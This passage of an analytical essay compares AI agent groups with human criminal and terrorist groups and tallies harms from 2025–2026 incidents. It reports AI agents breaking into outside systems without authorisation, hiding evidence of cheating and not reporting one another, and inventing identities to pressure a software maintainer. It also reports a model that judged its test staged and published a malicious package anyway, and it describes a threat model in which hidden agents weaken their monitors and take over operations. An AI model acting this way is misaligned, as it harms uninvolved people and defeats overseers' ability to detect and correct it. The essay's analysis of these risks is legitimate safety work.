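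She gives no date for the steps that might follow. The hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would unknowingly keep supplying compute and training better models, which the agents could recruit or corrupt. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents would gain control of its operations, perhaps when governments and armed forces depended on its products. In the interview, Cotra suggested 100 to 10,000 agents might run on a share of compute small enough to escape notice.

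The first step has the most evidence. The July agents were always short of running time, so extra agents without a budget would have helped them cheat. Cotra thinks they would probably have started some if they had found an easy way. The agents that got further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July may have had the permissions to do so, but they were so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff quickly shut them down.

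Cotra says she lacks the expertise and inside knowledge to fully judge how hard it would be to establish a foothold, and she acknowledges that dramatically better security could prevent it. The later steps are much more speculative. They require a company to miss the hidden group through successive generations of models, and Cotra accepts that people would have more chances to notice it if AI progress were slow.

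### Amodei's forecast of a botnet

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that in 6 to 12 months a group like the one in July could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a "persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

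A *botnet* is a network of computers and other devices that somebody has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The controller can use thousands of them at once to flood a website with traffic, or use them to send spam and steal passwords. A persistent botnet survives attempts to remove it. The devices in an ordinary botnet follow fairly simple instructions, but agents could look for new weaknesses as owners repaired the old ones, and try to recapture devices they had lost.

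Amodei bases his forecast on imagined agents about as misaligned as those in July but much more capable. He believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Imagining such agents is a reasonable way to think about the risk, but it doesn't produce the date or the sum of money in his forecast, and he doesn't show how he arrived at either. He also overstates the July evidence when he calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". Many took risks for the group, but others backed out or ignored its rules.

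Two security specialists doubted the forecast. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it is made up of many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out how the concept would become reality.

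Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, while agents need models and compute. The owners of commercial models can watch for abuse and cut it off, and attackers who use openly available models still have to pay for computers to run them on. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". But the infected devices would not need to run the models themselves, because agents in one data centre could direct millions of them. This limit on attackers therefore depends on how well people monitor data centres.

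The forecast looks more plausible if "the entire internet" is an exaggeration. Rahul Madduluri, the chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could have a worldwide impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. According to Gulf News, one faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals in 2024, with no attacker involved. A group of agents that could repeatedly cause failures on that scale might do as much economic damage as Amodei fears without controlling most of the internet. It would still cause a narrower range of harms than a terrorist network, unless the failures killed people.

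Amodei runs one of the companies whose products he is warning about. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) notes that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings about AI as hype. But his essay asks for limits on his own industry and commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the same day that companies should slow down and promised similar access, though this doesn't mean he endorses the botnet forecast.

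### What people claim about today and about 2027

Madduluri makes the boldest claim about the present, saying that persistent swarms can cause "many billions in damage today". Matt Chessen of RAND, a research organisation, told CBS News that agents' capabilities are already ahead of people's ability to monitor and evaluate them. His claim is about oversight, and he did not estimate the harm. Sabin reports that Google and Anthropic have found criminals and state hackers using groups of agents to automate attacks. Those cases support Madduluri's claim about scale, but they do not show agents acting on their own aims, because people chose the victims.

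Cotra and Amodei are mainly concerned with the near future. Cotra thinks a hidden foothold might already be possible and probably will be within six months, while Amodei puts the botnet he describes 6 to 12 months away. Chiodo and Hammond and colleagues describe a kind of danger but don't say when it will arrive.

Counted from the publication of their essays, Cotra's six months end in late February 2027, and Amodei's period runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027. Neither date had arrived by the beginning of December 2026, and nobody had publicly reported a botnet or lasting foothold of the kind they describe. When outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November, US homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, though he was 98% certain that the outages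 were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to technical problems, including a router installation and a software bug, and that neither officials nor the companies had found evidence of malicious AI.

The deadlines may pass without showing whether the forecasts were right. Both forecasts concern what agents will be *capable* of, so a year without known incidents would not refute them, and a successful hidden foothold would by definition be hard to detect. Controlled tests against a company's real defences would be more informative. The warnings may also change the outcome. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

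## The case that people remain the wrongdoers and agents their instruments

Many security specialists and computer scientists think that comparing agents to gangs puts the blame on the wrong party, because a person or a company is responsible for everything agents have done so far. Some of them blame carelessness. They say OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly and the agents behaved as anyone should have expected. Others worry more about criminals and armed groups that use agents as tools. Both sets of critics deny that agents act on harmful aims nobody gave them, which is what would make a group of agents a wrongdoer in its own right.

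### The negligence reading

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI was "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous models benefits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look unstoppable.

Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said in Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", in sandboxes that no security engineer would have approved. They communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, also calls the attack an example of negligence. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so it is hard to dismiss his verdict as hostility to the company. Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, objected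 that dramatic retellings hide the real cause, the training. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* quotes him as saying "There's no evil intent" and reports his view that the agents were solving the problem people had repeatedly trained them on.

This argument explains well where the agents' aim came from. OpenAI wanted high scores, trained the research model to be persistent and to work with others, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents chose Hugging Face as a target, but most of what made the attack possible resulted from what people at OpenAI did or failed to do. The argument also gives reason to doubt that such a group could keep going when people try to stop it, since ordinary precautions might have been enough. OpenAI's later experiments with its usual software and instructions support this doubt, though nobody outside the company has confirmed the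 results.

Khlaaf also doubts that we can learn much about the agents' skill from the attack. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in a part of his newsletter that he labels as AI-assisted, summarises her point as being that people can judge an attacker's ability only against the defences it faced. Agents that get in through an unprotected entrance have shown less skill than agents that break through a defence. In July the agents used credentials that people had left in public, but they also found previously unknown flaws in the software store.

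A few people have even suggested that OpenAI staged the break-in. Haggstrom reports that Hedvig Kjellström, a robotics professor at KTH in Stockholm, said it might have been a publicity stunt to show off the models. This is very unlikely, because Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, and outside investigators have since read the transcripts.

The main reply to the negligence reading is that an owner's carelessness doesn't make the agents' conduct harmless. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open is negligent, but the tiger is still dangerous. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff accepts that the agents are not sentient but denies that such a system is "simply a tool of its wielder", pointing out that the agents hid evidence of cheating and that none of the 1,200 reported the others to the company.

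Defenders of the negligence reading can answer that secure containment is all anyone needs, but that depends on how consistently people use it. According to the same writer, Anthropic and Meta discovered hacking incidents of their own only after OpenAI's became public, and the writer's nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, graded no leading company above C-plus for its safety practices. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that exists to test AI systems, had trouble. Fortune reports that during the institute's tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute said that nobody had specifically prompted this deception. A specialist interviewed by Scientific American called the lack of monitoring "the common failure".

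These cases support the claim that people are at fault, but they also suggest that the fault is widespread. If few owners are careful, agents that are safe only under careful owners are a serious danger.

*There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) extends the argument to incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, in which agents got into Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their tasks. Higgins thinks "rogue" is the wrong word because OpenAI does not appear to have forbidden the agents to do this. His evidence, the wording of a post by Sam Altman, is thin. Even if OpenAI did not forbid it, that would bear more on OpenAI's responsibility than on the risk to the databases.

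The computer scientist Stuart Russell treats responsibility and danger as separate questions. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI is just a product, and that governments can regulate it and pause its release. He also said that models are "doing felonies by themselves". Both can be true, because a manufacturer can be fully responsible for a product that does things the manufacturer never intended.

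Finding the responsible person may still be difficult. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, describes a "shell game" in which the designer, the company that deploys a system, its client and the final user can each blame someone else. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, published by Social Europe, adds that liability rules depend on connecting an actor, an action and a harm, which is hard when the harm results from thousands of interactions between agents. People could therefore be to blame in general even if a court could not hold any particular person liable.

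### Normal accidents

Khlaaf believes that good engineering would have prevented the attack. On a rival account, incidents of this kind are unavoidable. In 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are so tightly connected that one fault sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because such systems are bound to produce them, even if rarely.

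Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this idea to the July incident. Four fairly ordinary things together led to a break-in at another company, Hugging Face: a shared software store, a few impossible tasks, a paper describing an automated scorer and some passwords left online. Once the agents could run code on one server, their access spread through the company's systems before anyone locked them out.

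But the July incident is a fairly weak example of an accident that even flawless management could not have prevented, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June. Khlaaf's explanation fits these facts better. Perrow's idea is more useful for explaining why several organisations, with different systems and staff, had incidents within a few months.

Perrow wanted societies to consider redesigning or abandoning technologies that have normal accidents. The foundation's essay argues nearly the opposite, that people should often accept such accidents and learn from them. Its example is the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released to measure the size of the early internet. An error in his code made it spread out of control, and within hours it reached roughly 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. The incident led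 to the first national team for responding to computer emergencies, which began with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005.

On this account the agents, like the worm, were malfunctioning machinery with no aim. The comparison works for intent but less well for behaviour, because the worm followed fixed instructions, while the agents looked for another route when one failed and told each other what they had found. It is also optimistic to assume that accidents will stay small enough to learn from. "Normal" describes how accidents arise, not how large they are, so if Perrow was right and agents become more capable, people should expect worse accidents of the same kind. The essay itself warns that people may not have nearly two decades to prepare this time.

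### Whether the agents' words can be trusted

Much of the evidence that the July agents had aims and worked together comes from what they wrote. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) retold that material as a historical epic, describing three secret "civilizations" of agents, each arising from the remains of the last, and comparing two coordinating agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. The essay reached a huge audience within days and became the main target of criticism from people who thought the whole discussion had gone wrong.

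Critics accused Patel of anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to things that aren't human. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that he called the end of an agent's run a "death" and wrote of agents that "sacrificed" themselves, without any evidence that an agent felt anything or understood mortality. She thought this language drew attention away from the people at OpenAI, who had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told readers that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope", according to Axios. This is a fair correction about feelings, but it doesn't settle how much harm agents could do, since water running downhill can flood a town.

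In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport gives two reasons to distrust the reasoning that models write down. Several studies have found that this reasoning can be plausible but unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Research has also found that a model is more likely to produce science-fiction plots about AI running amok if its prompt mentions that it is an AI, because it learned from many such stories. An agent that writes about conspiring with other agents may therefore be repeating a cliché. Newport thinks it "borders on research malpractice" to present selected passages of this reasoning as signs of malice.

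Eryk Salvaggio is just as sceptical of "rogue AI" but disagrees with Newport about the role of the text a model writes. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, he argues that this text is the model's reasoning, because each word affects which words come next. If so, the text in the reasoning records helps determine what the model does, even if the records leave things out.

Rao proposes settling each case with an experiment that changes what an agent writes, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and checks whether the agent acts differently. Nobody has published such an experiment on the July agents, but one episode comes close. An agent had concluded that attacking Hugging Face would do unauthorised harm outside its task. When another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Its tools had not changed, so the message probably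 made the difference.

An AI agent with hacking tools could do as much damage by acting out a story about rebellion borrowed from science fiction as it could by acting on a grievance. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi first published in the *Economist*, describes language models as a vast store of human stories and practical knowledge that can tell a story about itself and then act it out. Farrell and Shalizi offer this as a correction to people who see AI as a god. The source of an agent's idea to rebel would matter mainly for prevention, since developers could try to remove such stories from the training data.

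Newport and Salvaggio also question whether the agents organised themselves, which is the first thing supporters of the comparison with gangs need to show. Newport originally explained a "swarm" as a way of managing prompts, in which one agent hands parts of its job to helpers to keep its working memory uncluttered. Readers pointed out that this was not what had happened, and on 1 September he corrected the essay to say that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate agents, which mostly did not start helpers. He added that cooperation was somewhat to be expected from a model trained for it. One reader noted that OpenAI had trained the research model with a tool for working with other agents, and that the habit seems to have carried over to the software store when the tool was missing. Another replied that it is still not obvious that hundreds of agents with separate tasks and no manager would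 cooperate well.

Salvaggio questions the number of agents, saying that "1,200 agents" is really one model run 1,200 times. This is nearly right, since almost all the attackers were instances of the research model. Running more copies may give more chances to catch a mistake, but the copies may also all make the same one, as the agents did about the scorer. The extra copies were still useful, though, because one instance found the Hugging Face credentials, another found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the rest could build on both discoveries.

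Rao thinks both camps believe a story that goes beyond the evidence. His example is James Thurber's Walter Mitty, a timid man who drives past a hospital and imagines himself a great surgeon. A real detail brings a familiar story to mind, and people then treat the rest of the story as if they had observed it. Later agents did use notes left by earlier ones, which resembles inheritance, but it doesn't follow that they had a civilisation or felt loyalty to it. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they conclude from ordinary security flaws that the agents' organisation was ordinary too.

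Rao separates three kinds of autonomy. The agents clearly planned for themselves, and to some degree they organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented a final goal of their own. This seems the fairest reading of the July evidence, and it leaves the sceptics with a good case about aims and a weaker one about organisation. Rao also suggests an experiment that could change this assessment, in which researchers would fix all of OpenAI's security mistakes, give many agents difficult separate tasks and a safe place to leave messages, and watch whether they organise again. If they did, Rao argues, bad security would explain why the agents escaped but not why they organised.

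Nobody has found a good way to avoid human words. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without them. One of Newport's readers argued for keeping some of them, because saying the agents *believed* that the scorer would check their transcripts lets us predict that they would have acted differently without that belief. Researchers can test a claim of that kind, but they have no comparable test for the claim that the agents were brave.

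### Human groups equipped with agents

People who see agents mainly as weapons worry about deliberate misuse more than accidents. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Criminals and spies already use agents, as in the GTG-1002 hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, expects malicious people to deploy swarms with advantages that the July agents lacked.

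This worry reflects a general view of AI as something people use. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Shalizi and two colleagues argue that people should think of large models less as intelligent agents than as a way to use what others have learned, like writing, print and internet search. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published more than a year before the July attack, similarly treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They pointed out that a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal to the model whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so much of the defence has to come from elsewhere, such as the recipient's email filter. Such defences also protect against agents that nobody is misusing, but only where somebody has thought to put them in place.

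The most detailed account of what armed groups could gain comes from Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not fought directly between the strongest states, and ask among other things how these affect the risk of catastrophic terrorism. They break the expected harm into three factors:

*expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity*

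The expected harm from catastrophic terrorism is the attempt rate (how often groups try to carry out an attack) times the success rate (the chance that an attempt works) times the severity (the harm done when it does). AI could therefore make terrorism much worse without producing any new weapon. If it doubled both the attempt rate and the success rate, expected harm would be four times as high.

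Kempkey and colleagues think AI is making the knowledge needed for an attack easier to get. Someone planning an attack has usually had to choose between working alone, secretly but without advice, and working with others, who can give advice but may also betray them. With AI, a planner can get advice without involving accomplices. The researchers therefore think capable agents would probably raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, and they cite documented plots in which people used AI. They are much less sure that AI would help armed groups coordinate with one another. It might shorten the decades that states have needed to build networks of allied militias, but there is no known case of AI enabling such cooperation where it was previously impossible.

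A group still needs materials, money and an organisation that can turn a plan into an attack, and a lack of knowledge has rarely been the only thing holding groups back. For nuclear weapons, the US National Academies concluded in 2024 that terrorists would need the help of a state, or a failure of the state or its controls. Practical skill is also hard to learn from text. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and according to Kempkey and colleagues, human skill has spread from war zones so far, not AI knowledge. A group also has to want mass killing, and many would risk losing the support of the local population they depend on for recruits and supplies.

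If this is right, the premise that agents can do most of what human groups do over a network, or through people they reach over it, is too strong for the worst kinds of violence. People would supply the motive and materials and carry out the violence, while agents supplied advice and labour. But the paper supports only a limited version of this conclusion. Its estimates cover whether each factor would rise, not by how much, and they all assume that armed groups can get sufficiently capable AI. Some of its evidence on what people can learn from models also dates from 2024, before today's systems existed.

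The last barrier may work differently for agents. A militia that massacres civilians may lose the villages that feed it, but a group of agents doesn't depend on villages for food. Agents acting without human direction would lack this restraint, though they would also lack the hatred or political cause that leads people to plan a massacre. Whether a group of agents can intend anything at all is a separate question for theories of group intention.

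Criminals also might not be able to keep agents as mere instruments. OpenAI built its agents, owned the computers they ran on and employed specialists to watch them, yet it took more than a week to learn that they had attacked Hugging Face. A ransomware crew would probably have less control, and less reason to care about damage to strangers. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war could make this worse, because fighters short of time and staff may deploy systems they can't supervise and give them more power than they otherwise would. They call this the most speculative part of their work. If attackers did lose control of their agents, they would still be guilty of the attack, but they might be unable to call it off, and arresting them might not end it.

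## The harm done so far by human groups and by AI agents

Courts, official inquiries and police forces have quantified the harm done by many human groups. The record for AI agents runs only from September 2025 to November 2026, and most of it comes from companies that sell AI or security software. No report on the agent cases below records a death.

### Six human groups

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee investigated the movement that year and reported that it had tens of thousands of followers and about $1 billion in assets. In 2004 the Tokyo District Court held the movement's leader responsible for 27 deaths, on the subway and elsewhere. Also in 2004, the 9/11 Commission found that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were carried out by 19 hijackers and cost between $400,000 and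 $500,000.

The figures for Conti, a ransomware crew, are FBI estimates that the US State Department published in 2022. Scattered Spider is a loose network of hackers known for talking their way past company help desks. Its figures are the prosecution's claims, taken from charges against one alleged member that US prosecutors made public in September 2025.

The scam compounds of South-East Asia are guarded sites whose workers defraud people online. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 how many people they held, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated the losses a year later. In December 2024, the leader of the Wharf Jérémie gang in Port-au-Prince, Haiti, blamed his child's fatal illness on elderly practitioners of Vodou. The UN's office in Haiti counted the people his gang then killed.

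| Group | Members | Money | Active | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Tens of thousands, though few took part in attacks | About $1 billion in assets | 1987–1995 | 27 deaths, thousands injured |
| 11 September cell | 19 hijackers, plus organisers abroad | $400,000–500,000 spent | About 1999–2001 | Nearly 3,000 deaths |
| Conti | Unknown | Over $150 million in ransoms | 2020–2022 | Over 1,000 victims |
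| Scattered Spider | Unknown | At least $115 million in ransoms | 2022–2025 | About 120 break-ins |
| Scam compounds | About 220,000 people held in Myanmar and Cambodia | See harm | Mainly since 2020 | $18–37 billion lost in East and South-East Asia in 2023 |
| Wharf Jérémie gang | About 300 | Unknown | Killings of 6–11 December 2024 | At least 207 deaths |

A group's size and wealth are poor guides to how much harm it does. The hijackers killed about a hundred times as many people as Aum did, with a tiny fraction of its money and followers. The Haitian gang did its harm in less than a week, without advanced weapons. Many of the people who send the fraudulent messages from the compounds are trafficking victims held by force, so it is misleading to call them members.

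### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into companies and government agencies. It called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. China responded by accusing the United States of using cybersecurity to smear it, according to Mint's *Chinese AI tool linked to hacks in Japan*. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation as probably the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention.

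People directed the operation and picked roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a system around Claude Code that broke each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) treats this as a clear example of safety failing to carry over from individual agents to a group, since every agent could pass a check that the whole operation would have failed.

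Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of requests that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, agents spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it. An operator then spent two to ten minutes reading their findings and approving the attack. Later, agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. People made the most important decisions: whether to go from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network, and which data to take.

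The 80–90% figure therefore measures the agents' share of the work and gives little information about who was in control. The agents let a small team do the work of a much larger one, but the team still chose the victims and could have stopped at any of these points.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins among the 30 or so targets. The agents often exaggerated their findings and sometimes made them up. They reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check every claim. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning victims. Its report doesn't include the number of agents involved or the value of the stolen information.

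### Criminals and spies with agents

A year later, this way of working had become common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found it among every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. A Russian espionage group used agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. In one break-in, the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

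Criminals also stole large amounts of data. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also took sets of login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A single French-speaking activist used stolen access to AI models to run agents, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

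These attackers still needed some skill to put their systems together. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer made this easier by publishing ARTEX, a free tool for testing a network's security. The user connects it to a language model and sets a goal, and its agents plan and carry out the steps. The engineer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating. In November the FBI warned that ARTEX let people with little technical expertise attack several targets at once, as The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports.

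One person, apparently acting alone, used AI to attack several South Korean financial firms in September and October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that 25,000 people were affected at one bank and 40,000 at another. The FBI put the total at about 67,000. The attacker also asked Claude to help him find online groups where he could sell the data.

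The largest known ARTEX campaign began on 17 October. Within 11 days, a Chinese-linked espionage group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda aimed the tool at more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and US defence companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the number of compromised targets at about 140, a figure CrowdStrike gave to another news outlet. The higher count includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the break-in had succeeded.

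Other victims reported less harm. A security firm found that attackers had used ARTEX against about 80 Japanese companies. The Straits Times' *Security firm finds China-linked AI agent behind Japan cyberattacks* says eight firms had disclosed leaks or possible leaks. An attack on the European Commission, detected on 22 October, disrupted internal applications for around ten days and kept staff out of the system that handles their pay and leave. The Commission confirmed the attackers had used AI tools, and an EU official named ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The Commission said it had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

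People have been handling fewer of the details of such attacks themselves. In September 2026, Google's security researchers said they had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November they had found a system that came close. A group of agents on an exposed server compared popular web applications before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote an attack for that flaw and launched it at sites that had not yet installed the update. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) reports that this was the first time the researchers had seen attackers automate the whole sequence without a human involved. Even so, a person had built the system for this purpose,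 and the choice of victims suggests that its operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

The cases without a human attacker are fewer and have done much less damage. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found that Claude had got into the live systems of three organisations. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, reports that this happened in six runs, the earliest in April, and involved three models.

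In each incident, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for developers to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to people unconnected to the test. The model had written in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that it was "not okay". It then decided the environment was staged and carried on.

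In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times, with internet access deliberately left on and the developers' filters against dangerous hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

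Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, sent files to real people, and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. The effort failed because the project's maintainer was suspicious and a member of the public opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI stopped all the tests within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm in the outside world. It admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

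Some tasks had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because agents also broke out of the task's limits when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

These incidents are better evidence about individual agents than about groups. AISI did find limited coordination, in which one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. Of the cases in the table below, only the attack on Hugging Face involved a large group of agents that chose a victim without human direction.

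| Case | Agents | Human direction | Systems reached | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | No count published | People chose targets and approved main steps | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful breached | Data stolen, value unknown |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Six runs | Nobody intended an attack on real systems | Three organisations and 15 outside computers | No loss figure |
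| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 | Nobody ordered the attack | 41 production servers | Source code and limited internal data taken |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Agents in 10 of 122 runs | Nobody ordered the 19 actions | Real people and a public software project targeted | None found |
| South Korean financial firms, September–October 2026 | No count published | Probably one person | Seven firms | Personal data of about 67,000 people |
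| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, reported October 2026 | No count published | A Chinese-aligned group using ARTEX | Access to more than 2,250 customers' systems | No loss figure |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | No count published | An operator gave instructions during attacks | Over 200 organisations targeted, 9 to 140 breached | Espionage, value unknown |
| European Commission, October 2026 | No count published | Attacker unknown | Several internal applications | About ten days of disruption |

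The government database break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 also belong with the cases that nobody ordered.

### How the yardstick decides the answer

Measured in deaths, the human groups did far more harm than the AI agents. Two of the six human groups killed more than 200 people each and Aum killed 27, while no one died in any of the agent cases in the table.

Human groups have also taken more money, although the gap is harder to measure. Conti and Scattered Spider each took over $100 million in ransoms. The sums in the agent cases are smaller or unreported. One Russian-speaking criminal who used agents sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anybody paid. Google's researchers describe attackers who broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI models at the companies' expense, with bills of up to $1 million.

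The FBI counted a much larger sum, $893 million, in losses from online crimes involving AI in 2025. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that most of this, $632 million, came from investment scams. The total covers any complaint that mentioned AI, which can include a fraudster using a chatbot or a faked voice, so it should not be counted as harm done by groups of agents. Reported losses from all investment scams came to $8.6 billion, and scams with a confirmed AI element accounted for about 7% of that.

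Agents look much more dangerous if attackers are judged by how many organisations they can get into, and how fast. Prosecutors attribute about 120 break-ins to Scattered Spider over some 40 months, or three a month. Vapor Panda carried out nine confirmed break-ins, and perhaps as many as 140, in 11 days. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person used to type up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could issue more than 1,500.

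But the number of break-ins is a poor measure of harm, because some matter far more than others. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, got into at least eight US telecommunications companies before ARTEX existed. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), the group stole call records and intercepted the calls and texts of people in government and politics. Few of the hundreds of organisations on Vapor Panda's list probably lost anything as sensitive. And Scattered Spider's victims paid an average of nearly $1 million per break-in, because its members wanted money and knew how to pressure companies.

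Most of the damage in the agents' table comes from cases in which people chose the victims. Those people might have done part of it anyway, so attributing all of it to the agents would overstate their role. A fairer measure would be the extra harm that agents made possible, which Anthropic calls "uplift" and describes in terms of speed, scale and depth. It is hard to estimate because nobody can rerun an attack without the AI, but a smaller campaign that the security firm Kaspersky investigated gives some idea of it. The attackers broke into an educational institution's network by hand, explored for about a day and then left it alone for two weeks. Once they had installed an agent-based tool, they controlled the network's main administrator accounts within three to four days.

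Without human direction, AI agents have so far carried out a few break-ins, stolen some code and data, and made a good deal of work for security staff. On present evidence, that is much less harm than Conti did, and far less than a violent gang can do in a week.

### The typical group and the worst one

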